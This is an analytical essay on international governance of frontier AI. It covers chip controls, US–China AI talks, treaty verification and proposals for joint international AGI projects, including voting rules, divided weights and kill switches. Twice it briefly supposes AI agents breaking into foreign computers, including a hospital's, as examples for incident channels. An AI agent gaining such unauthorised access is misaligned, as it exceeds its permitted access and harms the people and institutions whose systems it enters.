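Frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips, and few companies can make them. A government might therefore control the chips rather than the AI companies. This would be less intrusive than supervising every researcher, which is why the MIRI draft relies on chips.

AI companies, or the cloud firms that serve them, own the chips. An official who can enter a data centre and stop a training run has taken control of the company's most important decision, whatever the law calls that power. Chip controls make domestic supervision easier but do not remove the need for it.

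Export controls are an even weaker substitute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress on 3 December that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). China is also becoming less dependent on American chips. Alibaba says it is training the next generation of its Qwen model on chips of its own design, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. The United States can slow Chinese developers by refusing to sell them chips, but only Beijing could monitor or limit the chips that China makes for itself.

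The companies could also commit to limits themselves. Six companies signed the White House Accord in September, and in November Anthropic delayed training its next model. If the leading developers in both countries agreed on the same limit, the public might get much of the benefit of a treaty.

A foreign government could not rely on an agreement between companies, because they can abandon it and it would not cover military projects or rivals that stay out. Scher and colleagues also reject voluntary registration of chips, because some owners would refuse and each of the two powers would assume that the other was hiding chips. Company promises are more useful as preparation for a treaty, because a developer that already records its training runs and admits outside auditors would find it easier to obey a law that requires both.

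### More control could mean a faster race

A government that can stop a company's AI development may prefer to speed it up. Trump has said that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI means "super intelligence". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the United States "must stay ahead" (Frudd (2026), *Bessent*, Epoch Times). If officials with these views gained control of computing power, they might send more of it to the fastest developer.

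The government could use its control over AI companies to race, and how real that danger is depends on which powers it receives. Racing requires powers to direct companies, such as moving researchers to a government site or giving one company's chips to another. Congress could withhold those and grant the powers to inspect and forbid, which are what the draft agreement requires. It could also delay the power to stop training until China has passed a corresponding law, so that the government would not hold the power for long without a treaty. But no statute can prevent a president from encouraging companies to go faster, so domestic control is necessary for a treaty and does little to bring one about.

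An authoritarian leader could also misuse the treaty's powers against a country's own citizens, since the draft would have governments register computing centres, monitor training runs and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might otherwise leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They suggest narrow legal authority, openness and shared international control as safeguards. Their argument will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but others would be accepting definite surveillance to avoid an uncertain danger, and would need the safeguards in law before the monitoring began.

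### How each side reads the other's controls

The powers a government needs to carry out a treaty limiting AI might look from abroad like preparation for war. If Congress required every large data centre to register and let officials interrupt its work, Americans might regard this as a safety measure, but a Chinese analyst could reasonably see it as the first step towards reserving America's chips for the Pentagon. China's plan to monitor and dispatch computing power nationally could be read in the same two ways. The Cairo Review's essay reports that analysts in each country already tend to view the other's AI policy in military terms.

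On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China", as quoted in The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). He added that Washington still insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific. On 4 December the Chinese foreign ministry accused unnamed countries of creating a "technological iron curtain" through export controls. A Chinese official interpreting a new American chip rule has to decide which of these statements to believe.

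The risk that rivals will misread a government's powers over AI companies is a better reason to design those powers carefully than to do without them, because a government with no control over its AI companies also alarms its rivals. If OpenAI's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, learning that Washington had no authority over OpenAI would do little to reassure Beijing.

Government controls are easier to recognise as regulation when civilian officials run them, the thresholds are public and the rules cover every developer equally. America's review of new models is hard to interpret because the NSA's director decides which models qualify and the White House keeps the framework secret. An outsider cannot tell whether officials are keeping a dangerous model from the public or choosing one for the armed forces. China's filing rules are public and a civilian body enforces them, but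 outsiders cannot learn from them what the Party tells companies in private.

Regular contact between the American and Chinese armed forces can also help. Defence officials from the two countries held two days of talks on crisis communication in Washington in early November, and a maritime group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters. A similar group could explain new controls on computing before they take effect.

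### The US–China dialogue of 2026

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials expected the talks to give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Such insight would also help with a treaty, since neither side can trust a limit without knowing roughly what the other can do.

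The first meeting took place in September during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it. During President Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the two governments agreed to continue their dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House announcement, notes that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel. The announcement also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

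The US and Chinese governments use different names for their talks on AI. The White House calls them the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and says both leaders agreed on the term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". Two days later its spokesman spoke of an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" and said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). The difference hardly matters for a hotline, but it would matter for a treaty, which has to define the technology it limits.

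Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the talks to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in control of the technology, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that he made no commitment to slow AI development.

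Both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next round, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). In early December it was unclear whether the meeting had taken place, and neither side was known to have announced a result.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Xinhua reported more vaguely that Xi had called on both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. Neither government has explained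 how it would work in practice (Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander could comply by approving a whole operation or would have to approve every strike. In 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed, more narrowly, that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

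This pledge requires less domestic law than a limit on training would, because each government already commands its own armed forces. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that for the incident channel, both countries would first need rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). He gives the example of an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in the other country. If the developer did not tell its own government, the government would have nothing to pass on. The channel is therefore a small test of the argument for domestic control, since even an agreement that sets no limits depends on what a government can require its companies to disclose.

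The AI talks between China and the United States may soon deal more directly with companies' own decisions. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Abiri (2026) proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

### Would either power accept verification?

Chatham House, writing before the September agreement, considered enforceable limits politically unworkable for both China and the United States. It argued that China cannot let third parties examine confidential weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. It also argued that governments lack the computers, experts and legal authority to evaluate companies' models independently, and that companies have commercial reasons to resist inspection. It concluded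 that serious international rules might come only after a crisis.

Part of this argument is out of date, because the European Commission has had the legal authority to demand access to a model since August, though it still has far less money and expertise than the developers. The argument about American incentives also overlooks the fact that Washington can regulate OpenAI without a treaty but cannot regulate DeepSeek. Bessent calls Chinese models dangerous and blames them for AI-based attacks. If he believes that, a treaty could offer the United States limits on Chinese developers that no domestic law can impose.

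Other events support the sceptics. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its chip controls, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough at the summit despite the warmth between the leaders. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also told a reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear.

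The sceptical view would look weaker if the two governments took steps that cost them something:

- They could publish a definition of the incidents they must report and pass laws that make companies disclose them.
- They could put the military pledge in writing and explain how each side would check it.
- Either could give itself a legal power to stop a training run, and use it against a company it wanted to succeed.
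- Either could let an inspector from the other country, or from a neutral body, into a single commercial data centre.

More talks would be much weaker evidence, because both governments can hold them without giving anything up. A refusal to admit inspectors in 2026 would also be weak evidence of what either country would do after a serious accident.

The Cold War gives some reason to think that a great power can come to accept verification. The Soviet Union resisted inspections on its territory for decades, then agreed to them in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Starting in 1988, Soviet inspectors monitored the gates of a missile factory in Utah that a private company, Hercules, continued to own, while American inspectors did the same at a Soviet factory in Votkinsk.

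The inspectors in Utah could do their job by checking what left the building, without studying the missiles' designs. AI inspectors could likewise count chips and measure electricity use without seeing any weights. But under the MIRI draft, they would also check the methods used in permitted training runs, which would expose some of the processes that Chatham House expects China to protect. An early agreement would be easier to reach if it covered only the number and location of chips, but governments would then be less certain what the chips' owners were doing with them.

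## Joint international development projects

MIRI's draft treaty would stop everyone from training the most capable models. Other researchers want several governments to build such a model together, and some of them would also bar private companies from training frontier models. To enforce that ban, governments would need power over training, as they would under a treaty that limits it. The participating governments would also have to agree on who releases the joint model, who holds its weights and who profits from it.

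### Intelsat and its voting rules

The most detailed of these plans is "Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher William MacAskill modelled on the satellite network Intelsat. He set it out in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

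MacAskill presents the note as work in progress from research he does not plan to continue, and he expects many of the details to be wrong. In a footnote to a forum copy, *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, he says he has become more hesitant about the idea since writing it. One reason is that he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI pursue the goals they intend.

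Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the history of Intelsat, which ran the global network of communications satellites. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to build the network with other countries. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors. In 1964 the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that made Intelsat the network's owner. COMSAT managed the system, and outside companies competed to build the satellites. Members invested capital and received a return, satellite service and access to the technology. The first satellite went up in 1965, and by 1969 the network reached every continent.

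Votes depended on how much each country used the system, which the members first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. But on fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members with another 12.5%, which meant at least some Europeans. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, this extra requirement fell to 8.5% for matters such as budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely.

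The United States quickly got favourable terms in Intelsat by promising to renegotiate them. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American share of the vote at 40% and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and it became a private company in 2001.

### Nine founders and a closed frontier

MacAskill's plan has nine founding countries. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because the chip industry depends on their companies. He leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join later. The draft treaty in his appendix also invites other economies to become members, as well as companies worth more than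 $1 trillion. Anthropic has met that threshold since its stock-market listing in November.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the models. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, and it would own the results. MacAskill wants such a large lead because a developer that is far ahead can slow down at a dangerous moment without being overtaken.

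Members would also have to restrict frontier training outside the project. The main text describes a total ban, but the draft treaty allows others to train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations if the project approves and can verify that the model will not be able to automate much AI research. The project would therefore be licensing its own competitors. The threshold is ten times the one in the FRONTIER Act and about fifty times the largest Chinese training run known in October 2026, so companies could still build and sell capable models below it.

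Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they stayed below the threshold and did not attack members. They would receive a share of the profits, cheap but restricted use of the models over the internet, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke these conditions would lose all AI-related trade.

### Who could release a model

The United States would get 52% of the shares. The other eight founders would have 15% between them, and all countries in good standing would have 10% between them. Later buyers could acquire the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to shares, and a simple majority would decide most questions, so the United States could overrule everyone else on those questions.

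Releasing a model counts as a major decision, which according to the main text needs two thirds of the votes and the consent of at least two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. If Washington wants to release a finished model and every share carries a vote, it needs 14.7 percentage points more than its own share. The other founders hold 15 in total, so if almost any one of them refused, Washington would need votes from outside the founders.

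Companies can buy shares but get no votes. If they bought the whole 23%, only the other 77% of shares would carry votes, and the United States, with 52%, would hold 52/77 of the votes, or about 67.5%. That is just above the two-thirds threshold, which the United States would reach alone once 22% of all shares carried no vote. It would presumably also hold more than two thirds of the votes when the project starts, before anyone has bought any of the 23%.

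| Who can vote | Points with a vote | US share of the vote | Extra points the US needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shareholders | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| All except companies, which hold 23 points | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| All except countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| Only the founders | 67 | 77.6% | None |

MacAskill writes that only countries vote, but he does not say whether shares without a vote still count towards the total, so it is unclear which of these rows would apply. If they do count, the United States needs 14.7 points from other countries, however many shares companies buy. It is also unclear whether countries in good standing can vote. They own a tenth of the shares, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only.

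Where the United States has two thirds of the votes by itself, the only limit on it is the need for the founders' consent. To release a model, it would have to persuade five other founders, and any four could block it. But the draft treaty omits this requirement and asks only for two thirds of the vote on major decisions, which include changes to the treaty itself. Under that wording, the United States could in some circumstances release a model, publish its weights or rewrite the treaty against the wishes of every other member. The omission is probably an oversight, since the main text accompanying the treaty says that the most important decisions should come with meaningful limits on American power, but governments would be signing only the treaty.

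Intelsat's interim agreements avoided this weakness by requiring a fixed number of votes on top of America's. Selling non-voting shares to companies therefore could not have removed the need for allied support. MacAskill could adopt the same rule.

### Divided weights and kill switches

A country that hosts the project's data centres could ignore a vote it had lost. Half of them would be in the United States, so MacAskill proposes two physical safeguards. The project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts of them among the founding countries, so that they could be decrypted only if six founders agreed. Leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres.

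The forum copy suggests Shamir's secret sharing as a way to divide the weights. The method works on the key that decrypts them. A computer picks a random curve of the form

f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵,

in which k is the key, and gives each of the nine founders one point on it. Any six points determine the whole curve and therefore k. Five points fit every possible key equally well, so five founders who conspired would learn nothing. (The real method uses arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes this exactly true.)

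Secret sharing protects stored weights much better than weights in use. To run the model, a data centre has to decrypt the weights and load them onto its chips, and whoever controls the building might then copy them. The kill switch is supposed to cover this danger, but it could only stop the computers and would not affect a copy already taken elsewhere. MacAskill also doesn't specify whether one founder could use the switch alone. If so, a founder such as New Zealand could halt a trillion-dollar project, but if the founders had to agree first, they might take too long.

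He concedes that the United States might not accept the switches. As an alternative, each founder could own a fixed share of the chips and be able to destroy its share. The draft treaty includes neither version and doesn't mention dividing the weights.

### Belfield's four institutions

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, would approach a joint project in smaller steps. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four institutions that could grow out of existing ones over years or decades:

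1. **Domestic regulation.** Companies would report large training runs in advance and later need approval for them. Governments would audit data centres and eventually decide on risky releases.
2. **An International AI Agency.** Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would promote the technology and check that each country's regulation meets common standards.
3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Modelled on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, it would let a country import the best AI chips only if the agency had certified its regulation. A register would track each chip.
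4. **An allied partnership.** The United States, its democratic allies and leading companies would train frontier models together.

Access to chips is the main incentive for both companies and countries to join. A company that refuses regulation cannot accumulate enough chips, and a country that refuses inspection cannot import them. The scheme assumes that progress will keep requiring more computing power, and Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms would weaken the case for it.

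His model for the fourth institution is the F-35 fighter programme. Lockheed Martin leads the work for the US government, while allies contribute money and receive aircraft and contracts. The programme is notorious for delays and overspending. The AI partnership would start with one jointly funded training run and commit to each larger one only if the last had gone well.

Allies would have less say than in MacAskill's plan. Belfield considers formal voting unlikely because it could end in deadlock or in the United States being outvoted. He expects the US government to make the decisions after informing or consulting its allies, whose main leverage would be their ability to leave. The data centres would probably be in the United States. Participants could use the finished model over the internet, or the partnership could send the weights to licensed organisations in each country, under supervision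 to prevent copying.

Belfield uses his own judgment to rank this partnership against a private project and a purely American state project on seven qualities. The partnership comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. Its top ranking for resistance to misuse depends on allies noticing misuse and objecting to it, which is harder when they only hear about decisions from the government that made them.

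### A project without the United States and China

Both plans give Washington most of the control. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) would leave out both leading powers. Twenty-nine researchers, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published the memo with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in November 2025. It is addressed to "bridge powers", also called middle powers, which are countries with real strengths in AI that are too small to stay at the frontier alone.

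According to the blueprint, such countries are vulnerable if they rely on foreign models, because the supplier can copy their data, cut off their access or reserve the best versions for itself. If they avoid foreign models, their economies and armed forces may fall behind. Downloading published weights is only a partial solution, because the blueprint predicts that security agencies will stop the release of the strongest open models. China's proposed licensing of its largest models has made that prediction more credible since October 2026.

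The partnership would pool computing power, researchers and data. An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training a model to writing a book, a large cost that stays the same however many people read it. Ten countries that each train a model pay for the same work ten times. Answering users' questions is like printing copies, and each country can pay for its own.

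The blueprint leaves most questions of control open. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. The blueprint recommends a management that can act quickly under the members' supervision, but it doesn't propose a voting formula. Leaving these matters open makes the proposal easier to agree with than MacAskill's but harder to test, because countries would probably quarrel over them.

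### Where private ownership survives

The three proposals ask very different things of governments.

| | Intelsat for AGI | Belfield's allied partnership | Blueprint without the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Members and companies buy shares, with the US paying most | Governments and private investors, in growing stages | Members give money, computing power, data or staff |
| Rival projects | Members forbid frontier training that the project has not approved | The newest chips go first, and perhaps only, to the partnership | They continue |
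| Releases | Two thirds of the votes, plus six founders in the main text | The US government, after consulting the others | For the founders to decide |
| Weights | Encrypted and divided among the founders | Held centrally or by licensed organisations | For the founders to decide |

The blueprint threatens private ownership least, because no company has to stop any of its work and firms in member countries could build products on the joint model. Their main complaint might be that taxpayers were funding a competitor.

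MacAskill's plan would also leave the companies' shares with their owners, but it could transform the business. A developer that the project hired would become a contractor. For the most capable models, the project would control training, release, customers, uses and weights, and would take the profits. The company would keep its managers but little else that mattered at the frontier. A developer that the project did not hire would be worse off, because it would need permission from a body with strong reasons to refuse. Its shareholders would own a company that had lost its main line of work, and the plan offers them no compensation. Here a joint project comes close to nationalisation, although an international organisation would take over the decisions and the state would buy nothing. In the United States, shareholders would probably argue that the ban was a taking of their property.

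Belfield rejects nationalisation. He thinks it would cost trillions of dollars or provoke long lawsuits, and he wants companies to join because they expect to profit. Once the partnership was doing well, however, it would absorb the remaining private and national projects. Belfield stresses that private training would remain legal, but the partnership would be the first, and possibly the only, customer for the newest chips. A developer that joined because it could not buy those chips would hardly be joining voluntarily. This pressure would take effect more slowly than a ban because companies would keep the chips they already owned. The rule would also have to cover Google, which designs its own chips. Belfield admits that this would be a major intervention in the market and would concentrate power further.

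State ownership and compulsion do not always go together. In *The Moonshot* (June 2026), the policy analyst Anton Leicht describes a far more expensive project for middle powers. He suggests that governments buy about half of their countries' AI sector at close to its current value, including teams from companies such as France's Mistral, and merge what they buy into a new developer. Treasuries would own this developer at first and sell part of it later. It would be state-owned in the ordinary sense, but rival companies could still train whatever they liked.

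### Why would Washington share control?

Intelsat shows that the United States has shared a technology it could have built alone. COMSAT had already ordered its first satellite before the interim agreements, and European governments gave up the idea of a rival system because they lacked the technology. Washington invited them because it wanted to win over developing countries in the Cold War and did not want the telephone company AT&T to build a network that served only rich countries. It also needed other countries to provide ground stations and agree on radio frequencies.

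The comparison between Intelsat and AI is mixed. America depends more on its allies for AI than it did for communications satellites, since only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But AGI would matter much more to the armed forces, which makes it harder to share. Intelsat's members also did not have to close down a profitable industry, whereas America's leading AI developers are private companies whose investors expect to own what they build.

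MacAskill argues that a joint project would offer the United States money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. Other countries could also threaten to withhold equipment, ban their citizens from working on American projects or start a project of their own. He thinks these threats need not be very credible, because the United States would give up so little. However, the easier the terms are for the United States to accept, the less they protect the allies who are supposed to restrain it.

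Allies also have less leverage over the United States than their role in the chip supply chain suggests. Belfield points out that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States to defend them against China, so they could hardly cut off its chip supplies. He proposes an allied project without the United States only as a second-best option, useful mainly in bargaining.

MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely if American leaders come to believe that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, but he thinks they probably will not. That belief could also make a joint project less likely, because a president who thinks, as Trump does, that whoever wins superintelligence wins has little reason to give eight foreign governments a say over it.

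### Could middle powers afford a frontier model?

In October 2025 the United States had known AI computing power equivalent to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the other six members of the G7 together had the equivalent of 79,000. Abecassis and colleagues expect the six countries' position to improve, partly because the European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. They project that a leading training run in 2028 will cost $6.6 billion and the computers for it will cost $20.6 billion, which several rich countries could easily afford together.

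These figures are probably too low for the task. The blueprint warns that they are uncertain, that they cover one run and one cluster, and that a developer needs several runs a year. It projected that a leading cluster would cost $5.7 billion to buy in 2026, but Leicht reports that Anthropic alone was paying xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent one, so five months' rent exceeded the projected purchase price. MacAskill's estimate is, if anything, too high. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, while extending the blueprint's growth rate to 2030 gives about $38 billion.

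Leicht's estimate of about $500 billion over four years is the most useful of the three because it covers the cost of a whole company, not just a training run. He describes his numbers as informed guesses.

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and data centres for them | 275–300 |
| Payments to households, industries and regions that might oppose the project | 80 |
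| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing companies | 25 |
| Renting computers until the new ones are ready | 25 |
| Energy | 13 |
| Foreign AI systems that write code | 3 |

He expects the European Union, Canada and Australia to form the core, since Britain, Japan and South Korea might prefer to stay close to the United States. For the core members, $125 billion a year would be roughly half a percent of their combined economic output. They could raise that much, but their finance ministers would have to bet that a new organisation could catch up with companies that already have better models.

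Money would also not guarantee access to the chips, which American companies design and the US government can embargo. Leicht proposes threatening to withhold European chipmaking machines and materials if the United States stops the sales. He hopes that Nvidia would then lobby for the project, but he calls the plan a highly risky bet. Recruiting staff would also be difficult. According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but this includes people who moved to California years ago and may not want to leave. Leicht would pay senior researchers $5–8 million a year each. Even then, they would start without the advanced AI systems that now do much of the programming at American developers.

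Abecassis and colleagues hope to avoid some of this expense through better methods, and cite DeepSeek and Mistral as companies that came near the frontier cheaply. Leicht answers that the famous low figures for Chinese models cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it, the later refinement or the AI systems that help with the research. His argument is stronger as long as the current way of building models continues. A new method could change that, but the large American developers have more computing power to search for one.

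### After the June shutdown

The case for a project by middle powers predates the American order that cut off Anthropic's models. At Davos in January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to work together against coercion by larger ones. Before India's AI summit in February, the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* called on the EU to start a group to share the costs of frontier development. At the time, such papers warned of the risk of losing access to an American model.

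The loss of access to American AI came only days before the G7 leaders met in the French resort of Evian, and the immediate response was to seek renewed access on firmer terms. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries or their companies access to advanced American models. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one.

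By autumn, discussion had turned to cooperation among the middle powers themselves. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that none of them alone can match American or Chinese AI, but together they can keep some freedom of choice. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to promote this cooperation. Tapscott's *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (2026) supports a proposal for Canada and the EU to outline a charter of middle powers at their summit in Montreal. A charter would be a much smaller commitment than a joint developer with a budget in the hundreds of billions.

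The shutdown also makes MacAskill's voting rules look less reassuring. His draft treaty treats deploying a model as a major decision but does not mention withdrawing one, so withdrawal might need only a simple majority, which the United States holds. An ally that lost Fable in June would want a vote on withdrawal. It would also want a promise that American export law could not override the project, since half of the computers, and probably the company running them, would be American.

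It is more doubtful whether the June order justifies building a rival model. Leicht's case for the $500 billion project depends on Washington being unreliable and on countries without their own frontier model being at the mercy of those that have one. The order is good evidence for the first claim but little evidence for the second, since the controls ended after 18 days and Leicht himself regards the harm to allies as an accident of American domestic policy. He sees no value in building a model that stays a few months behind the leaders, because it would not protect anyone if Washington withheld the best models, and importing those models would be cheaper if it did not. For now, he expects governments to negotiate access agreements and attract American investment, because no cabinet is likely to approve the cost of independence.
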